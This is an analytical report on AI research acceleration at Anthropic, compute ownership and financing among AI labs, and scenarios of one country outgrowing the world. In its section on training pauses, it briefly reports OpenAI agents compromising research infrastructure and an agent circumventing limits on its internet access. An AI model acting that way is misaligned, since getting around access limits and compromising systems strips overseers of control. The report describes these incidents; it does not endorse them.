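An observer can check whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than they used to, instead of counting code or asking staff. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

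That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

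METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

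A new way of training can apparently nearly double the pace of AI progress by itself, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a speedup to AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. METR argues that this time is different, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

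#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

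According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold in that model's system card, a safety document dated one day before the prospectus declaration. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast, and outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

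#### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra treats a model's capabilities as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must improve three times as fast to raise the total from two units to four.

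Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that initially doubling the pace takes four to nine times as much. Keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour because the easiest discoveries come first, and Cotra guesses that the multiple is now about ten.

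In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. Cotra's depends on the assumed balance between labour and compute. In May, METR (2026) had found an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

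### Can the loop keep itself going?

A laboratory can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. This differs from what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. The model then combines three effects:

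- *a* is the percentage change in the amount of efficiency gained each year when existing efficiency is 1 percent higher and AI gives no extra help.
- *b* is the percentage change in the amount gained each year when AI capabilities are 1 percent better.
- *c* is the percentage change in AI capabilities when efficiency is 1 percent higher.

Progress accelerates by itself if:

a + b × c > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate rises only if the yearly gain grows by a larger percentage than efficiency does. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is then 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless the laboratory adds people or compute. If AI becomes more useful for research and *b* rises to 1.4, the total rises to 1.1 and progress speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find.

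Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that software progress could nonetheless keep accelerating once AI automated AI research, even if nobody built more chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. If each doubling then requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If each requires three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

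The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, *b* falls when this happens. It can also fall if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research directions, because the work then has to wait for a few humans to choose them. Cotra's square-root rule already includes a mild version of the compute problem, since ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the progress. The gain would be smaller if experiments are harder to replace with thought than this rule assumes.

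Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and say it has been increasing. Compounded over the 14 points that the frontier has been gaining each year, 9 percent per point makes research about 3.3 times as productive, while 15 percent would make it seven times as productive.

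That estimate came out in September, before METR's findings. A few months earlier, when Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos 5, they reported a productivity gain half as large. At 15 percent per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the staff's reports would meet the condition only if the newer model were at most five points better than Mythos 5. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic's internal scale differs from Epoch's.

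In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the sceptic Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's evidence from unreleased models weakens his case, since Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. But METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, and a model could improve quickly on those without getting better at open-ended research. CNA reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. But METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. Outside testers may not settle the question soon, because research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*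 (2026).

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could let a laboratory widen its lead if that laboratory alone had AI's help with research and spent the resulting income on more compute.

### Have rivals sped up as much?

METR examined only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of another laboratory. The closest substitute is METR's calculation using models from all developers, which gave an acceleration of 1.4 times, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. This might mean that Anthropic's rivals have sped up less. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

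Anthropic hasn't pulled away in public rankings. If it had progressed at twice its old pace for a year while its rivals kept to theirs, it would have gained about 14 points on them in Epoch's index. But in September 2026, its best released model was two points behind OpenAI's. Anthropic may have started behind, its rivals may have accelerated too, or its gains may be in unreleased models. The last explanation has some support, since METR's estimate includes three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

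The staff reports allow a rough estimate of how much such private models could matter. Suppose Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, while a rival's researchers get only the sixfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos 5. Under Cotra's square-root rule, Anthropic's algorithms would improve about 3.5 times as fast as without AI, and the rival's about 2.4 times. Adding the steady contribution from compute brings overall progress to 2.2 times the pace without AI for Anthropic and 1.7 times for the rival. Each year, Anthropic would gain on the rival by about six months of progress at the pace without AI. The calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the advantage disappears if the rival has an equally good internal model. OpenAI does keep some models private, including the one behind its mathematics manuscripts.

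Anthropic's redactions are indirect evidence that it knows something useful to its rivals. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage lies partly in methods that others could copy. That part of its lead would last only while the methods stayed secret, and staff who changed jobs could reveal them.

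A proper comparison would need the same figures from several laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three kinds of data: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The last would be much more useful than the share of code written by AI, because it counts discoveries. Companies could report these figures without revealing how their methods work. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency grew faster than its rivals' for several model generations, and AI produced a growing share of its advances, that would be strong evidence that its lead was self-reinforcing.

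### Pauses can hide or close a gap

Leading laboratories can also slow themselves down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing most training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

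If a leader stops research completely, its rivals can close the gap. A one-month stop would cut a four-month lead to three months if both had been moving at the same speed. But if the rival's research had doubled in speed, the rival would gain two months of progress, measured at the old pace, during that month.

Laboratories seldom stop completely, though. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by another 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, and its figures imply that total computing power for this training fell by only about 2 percent. Research on other models can still produce methods that later help the restricted one, so the pause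 on Astra probably set OpenAI back less than a complete stop would have.

If a leader only delays a release, rivals may narrow the gap with its public models while its own researchers keep using the unreleased one. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and took first place on some tests. Outsiders can't tell from the public record how much research OpenAI lost in between.

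Laboratories' statements about pausing give some further evidence of how secure they think their leads are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But Anthropic also argued in June that a laboratory pausing alone would merely change who leads, The Next Web reports. Anthropic has an interest in not having to stop alone, but if it was right, no laboratory then had a lead that could survive a long pause. If a leader stopped all its research for six months and was still ahead when it resumed, that would be good evidence that this had changed.

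## Who controls the chips, data centres and money?

A laboratory can hide its research progress more easily than the computing power behind it. Suppliers, lenders and local officials learn of plans to order chips, build a data centre and connect it to the grid long before customers see a new model. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A large contract signed now therefore gives some idea of what a laboratory hopes to train and sell in late 2027 or early 2028.

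An AI laboratory spends its revenue on compute, which it uses to improve its models and serve more customers, and this brings in more revenue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 2 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, paying sales partners and marketing its products, so investors funded nearly all its research. A year later it kept 66 cents, or nearly $11 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. That more than covered its compute for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $5.9 billion.

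Like the research loop, this one widens a lead only if it gives the leader more compute than it gives rivals (Sytsma's reinvestment term, μ).

### How the compute is divided

Epoch AI measures compute in Nvidia H100s, an AI chip from 2022, so a newer and faster chip counts as several. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google first with about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a longform.social article citing Epoch's figures.

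The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI are not the ones that own the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each laboratory had in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Laboratory | Compute used (million H100s) | 90 percent interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
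| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. DeepMind's interval is especially wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and products such as search. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

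Owning the largest data centre is weak evidence of a lasting lead, because rivals can soon build larger ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026 with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record has changed hands several times. At that rate, a record-holder that stopped building would have half the capacity of the largest site seven months later.

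Epoch's estimates of ownership start from chip sales. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues instead searched public records for individual systems, counting each one that had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. They found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, which is too little to show who leads now, but their data go back to 2019. Companies' share of the compute they found rose from 40 percent that year to 80 percent in 2025, and most of that gain came out of the shares of governments and universities. Each year, the leading systems had 1.6 times as many chips as the year before, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast.

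Shares of compute can shift quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Their share couldn't keep rising for long after that. While it rises, each company can expand by buying capacity that other industries would have used. Once it stops rising, each would have to grow more slowly, get chipmakers to build faster or take capacity from the other.

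### Owned, rented or only promised

A company that owns its chips can quickly switch them from serving customers to research, though it may share control of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors co-own some data centres, and a company may have pledged others as security for loans.

A company that rents chips can use them only as its contract allows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company serves a laboratory's model to its own customers, the laboratory may be unable to switch that compute to research. The chips' owner may also want them back. The investment site inter.capital reports that Anthropic's deal to rent data centres from SpaceX lets either side leave on 90 days' notice.

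A contract for future capacity is an even weaker measure of what a laboratory can do, because the data centre may open late or never, and the contract also creates a debt. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

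Other totals for Anthropic differ widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the figure in her title, while The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* gives $895.4 billion through 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares $518 billion from Reuters with $807 billion from MarketWatch. It explains that the two figures come from different documents and that the larger one includes spending that may never happen. None of these totals measures the compute Anthropic has today, so they aren't comparable with the chips Google owns.

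Anthropic is now trying to control more of its own computing supply. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land and electricity and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic will buy or lease the equipment inside. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* says the aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. This is expensive because, according to Tully, chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost and lose their value much sooner than the building does.

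### From chipmaking machines to electricity

All the laboratories in the table depend on the same few suppliers further up the supply chain. Nobody publishes reliable estimates of how long replacing each supplier would take, so the times below are rough judgements based on past projects.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to a substitute | Who could cut off whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Ten years or more | ASML could stop new advanced chip factories anywhere |
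| Chip manufacture and packaging | TSMC | Four or five years for a new factory | TSMC could stop Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | One or two years to switch supplier | Any of the three could slow the chip designers it supplies |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | One to three years for a new design | Nvidia could stop cloud firms that have no chips of their own |
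| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | One to three years | Cloud firms could stop OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | About five years for a new power plant to connect | They could delay any data centre |

ASML and its partners spent about two decades developing the light source and mirrors for its most advanced machines before phones with chips made on those machines went on sale in 2019. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. A company without TSMC's experience would probably need longer. Designing a chip can be much quicker. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, built and installed the company's first AI chip in 15 months.

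That last case matters for judging Nvidia. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at 86 percent, but this figure probably leaves out the chips that Google makes for itself and its cloud customers. Those chips provide the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s, nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. Nvidia could badly damage a laboratory that uses only its chips, but Google trains frontier models without them.

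No single company controls electricity the way ASML controls the most advanced chipmaking machines, but waiting for power may delay more projects. American power plants now wait five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, and Akimitsu adds that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Paying more for chips does little to shorten that wait. A company that already has a connection can replace its old chips with new ones at the same site and stay ahead of a richer rival that is still waiting.

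Governments can also order a supplier to stop selling to a customer, as they do with export controls. Without such an order, ASML and TSMC have little reason to cut off good customers. Data centre owners are a more immediate danger to an independent laboratory because most of them sell AI models too.

#### Landlords who are also rivals

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists Anthropic's commitments to four suppliers: up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Each accounts for less than a third of the total. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic but not necessarily stop it. The SpaceX commitment, the largest, may also be the easiest to end if the 90-day clause in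 the original deal carried over to the later agreements that enlarged it.

OpenAI was more exposed in 2025, when close to half of its total costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It has since signed with Amazon as well.

Companies that rent out computing capacity also depend on their customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. If SpaceX took the chips back, it would lose this income, and its own laboratory would have to make better use of them. SpaceX could quickly find another customer during a compute shortage, so its threat to end the deal is strongest then.

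### Who earns and who spends

The available accounts differ in quality. OpenAI has not published its audited 2025 figures, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. A much higher figure for September 2026 comes from Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, except those for the third quarter, which come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The platforms' revenues come from their annual reports. Quartz (2026) gives their combined capital spending in 2025, and another Tom's Hardware article, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives the 2026 plan. Fortune reported Nvidia's quarterly revenue in August.

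| Company | Revenue | Spending | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion (2025); near $70 billion a year (September 2026) | $34 billion in total (2025); about $50 billion on compute (2026 plan) | 2025: audited, leaked. September: unnamed sources. Plan: testimony by its president |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026); about $17 billion (third quarter) | $8.9 billion, then $9.9 billion, on compute | Company-stated |
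| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $717 billion, $403 billion, $282 billion and $201 billion (financial year 2025) | $413 billion of capital spending together (2025); about $725 billion (2026 plan) | Revenue: audited. Plan: company-stated |
| Nvidia | $96.2 billion (quarter to 26 July 2026) | Up to $10 billion pledged to Anthropic | Company-stated |

Adding up the spending column would count some money several times. When Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, Amazon can use that money to buy chips from Nvidia, and the same dollar then appears as Anthropic's compute cost, Amazon's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue.

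OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't directly comparable. If a cloud company sold its customers $100 worth of access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic would record $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI would have recorded only $20 from the same sale of its own models. Part of the rise in OpenAI's revenue since 2025 could therefore come from a change in accounting.

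#### How much of its compute bill can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's revenue was half its compute bill in the first half of 2025 and 1.8 times its compute bill in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, staff, sales partners and other non-compute costs used about $8.0 billion of that revenue, which left $8.25 billion towards a compute bill of $8.95 billion. By this measure, revenue covered 92 percent of the compute bill and outside capital covered the other 8 percent, or about $700 million.

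Some of those other costs, such as paying staff in shares, used no cash. Excluding these non-cash costs, Tully reports, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, so its customers covered the whole bill. OpenAI was in a much weaker position in 2025, when its entire revenue would have covered only about four fifths of its cloud bill, which press reports put at $16 billion.

Anthropic's position may not last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. If revenue and other cash costs stayed at third-quarter levels, the company would have about $50 billion a year for compute. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts as cash on hand would cover the remaining $53 billion a year for about two and a half years. This assumes that sales stop growing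 just as the new data centres open, which would be surprising after revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter alone. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while it can't leave most of its contracts.

### When suppliers pay their own customers

Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI firms comes back to them as payment for computing. In 2023, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

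This can exaggerate demand. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a laboratory with only $1 billion of sales, and the laboratory spends the $5 billion on the investor's cloud service. The cloud company reports $5 billion of new revenue and announces that demand for AI is booming, although the laboratory's customers have spent only $1 billion. If other investors then value the laboratory more highly because of the reported demand, the cloud company can also report a profit on its shares in the laboratory.

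Suppliers can also support a customer without buying its shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would guarantee the lenders part of the chips' later value. As of June, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed. UA.News reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

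None of this is improper in itself. A supplier often knows better than a bank whether a customer has good prospects, and it may be right to back a young company that will later support itself. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses its investment and its sales at the same time, as telephone equipment makers did after lending to their customers in the 1990s.

Comparing a laboratory's sales to outsiders with its payments to suppliers shows roughly how much circular financing from suppliers matters. For Anthropic it matters much less than in 2023, because sales now exceed the compute bill. Analysts should still check who the customers are. If many are start-ups paying for AI with investors' money, part of the demand would disappear in a downturn, even though no supplier had financed it.

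Circular financing can nonetheless strengthen a leader, because a laboratory funded by rich suppliers can train models that its own revenue could not pay for. But its growth then depends on the suppliers continuing to fund it, so that growth is poor evidence that the lead is self-reinforcing.

### Is heavy spending a lasting barrier?

Very few companies can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Those that signed compute contracts early also have an advantage during a shortage. Epoch AI found in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, even though newer chips do more for the money. Higher prices affected Anthropic in the third quarter, when it had to rent about $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. The ratio of its revenue to its compute costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72.

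Owning chips is a weak barrier because rivals can soon buy better ones. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a rival that waited five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on Google's chips, could get the same computing power for about 27 percent of the original price. Growth in the world's supply reduces an owner's advantage even faster. The world's total compute tripled in 2025, so a laboratory that started the year with 10 percent of it and bought no more would have ended with about 3 percent.

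A leader therefore has to keep outspending its rivals to hold its share, and any lasting advantage must come from its source of funding. Grid connections are an exception because they outlast several generations of chips. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

Recent history also suggests that the barrier is not strong. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by late 2024 it had the largest AI data centre in the world. By 2026 it was renting that data centre to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but it needed much of that compute for advertising and social media, and its models were well behind. Rich newcomers could buy compute within a couple of years, but that did not give them a leading model or the customers to pay for the next one. Anthropic doesn't seem to regard spending as sufficient protection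 either. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

If investors became less willing to fund AI, the barrier could rise for some companies and disappear for others. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports a worldwide sell-off of AI shares, with some investors cutting their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could keep building with profits from their older businesses, while a laboratory with fixed bills might have to sell itself or give up capacity. Even Meta, which is very profitable, is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

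Heavy spending keeps out most newcomers but is much less of a barrier between the half-dozen companies that can already afford it. It would become a barrier between them too if one company's share of newly installed compute rose every year, its customers paid for the increase, and its rivals had the money to match it but couldn't find chips or electricity to buy.

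## Could one country pull away from the rest, and how would it show?

A government can widen its country's AI lead in ways no company can. It can forbid chip suppliers to sell to its rivals and order its own firms to keep their best technology at home, whereas a laboratory short of chips has to bargain with its suppliers. In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether the country leading in AI could outgrow all the others combined. He calls his answer tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

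### Growth that gets faster as it goes

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. This is exponential growth, in which output rises by roughly the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 2 percent a year and one starts with twice the other's output, that country will still have twice as much in a century.

Davidson argues that AGI could make growth speed up. An economy could invest its output in AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more AI systems and robots. He illustrates this with a formula:

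Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is years since the start, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. The table applies the formula to two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k at 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
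| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

Both countries follow the same rule, and the leader pulls away only because it started larger. The ratio of their outputs takes 25 years to rise from 2 to 3 but only nine to rise from 6 to 51. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then. Even so, the table shows why a government that waited for a large gap in output would have little time to respond.

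Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. A common reason is that the slowest tasks would hold back the whole economy, as they do in AI research. Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that machines take over physical work as well as mental work. His argument therefore depends as much on robots as on AI models, and robots are much further from replacing people.

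### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Countries that trade with each other pool many of their sources of growth, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, their bloc would be three times as large as the United States, and they would have the advantage under the formula.

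Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country needs more than half of the world's output before it can pull away alone. He thinks AI might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is 25 percent, so it can't rise eightfold, but it would reach 73 percent if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same. The comparison favors his conclusion, since Britain started from a much smaller share.

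The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. As a bloc, they would meet Davidson's condition today.

However, no country makes everything it needs, and breaking off trade would greatly reduce its output. Davidson imagines that the United States produces more than half of the world's output, stops trading, and causes every country's output to fall by two thirds. The United States would still be ahead, and faster growth would make isolation more attractive by shortening the recovery. Recovering the lost output would take almost 50 years at the historical growth rate, but only 19 months if the economy doubled every year.

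This reply works only if the losses are about equal. Suppose the United States produces 60 of every 100 units of world output. If its output fell by two thirds and everyone else's fell by half, both sides would produce 20, and the United States would no longer have a majority. American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, while foreign companies depend on American software and AI models, so it isn't obvious who would lose more. Davidson considers a gradual separation more likely than a sudden one. He also suggests that a country able to leave could use the threat to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

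A leading bloc might also fear setting a precedent. If 100 people each control 1 percent of the economy, and 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson answers that some would take the risk anyway, that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make binding promises. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

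That last reply is convincing for a country but not for an alliance, because an alliance's members can leave. The bloc that already has enough output to pull away is therefore also the most likely to break up while trying.

### How fast could others copy?

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. An American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the factory's owners could keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban its own companies from making profitable sales, and Chinese companies might then make those sales instead.

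Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that copying might be too slow to matter. Foreign engineers who take a product apart work at human speed. If they needed six months to copy it while AI made the leader's technology advance at 100 times the normal pace, they would finish 50 years of normal progress behind. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret research and few people would know the results.

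Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, which is usually easier. If it speeds up copying by the same factor, the six months shrink to less than two days. Kokotajlo answered that this requires the follower to have equally good AI, and he was imagining a leader that kept its best systems for itself. Davidson granted that a six-month lead might then be too large to overcome by copying. But he expected the burst of software progress to slow eventually, and followers would then get similar AI while the leader was still building factories.

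The disagreement is therefore about how quickly the leader could expand its industry during its lead. To go from a quarter to half of the world's industrial capacity in six months while everyone else stood still, a country would have to triple its capacity, which means doubling it every 3.8 months. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the same expansion would take 19 months. Kokotajlo thinks much faster growth is possible, but neither has evidence from an automated economy, since none exists.

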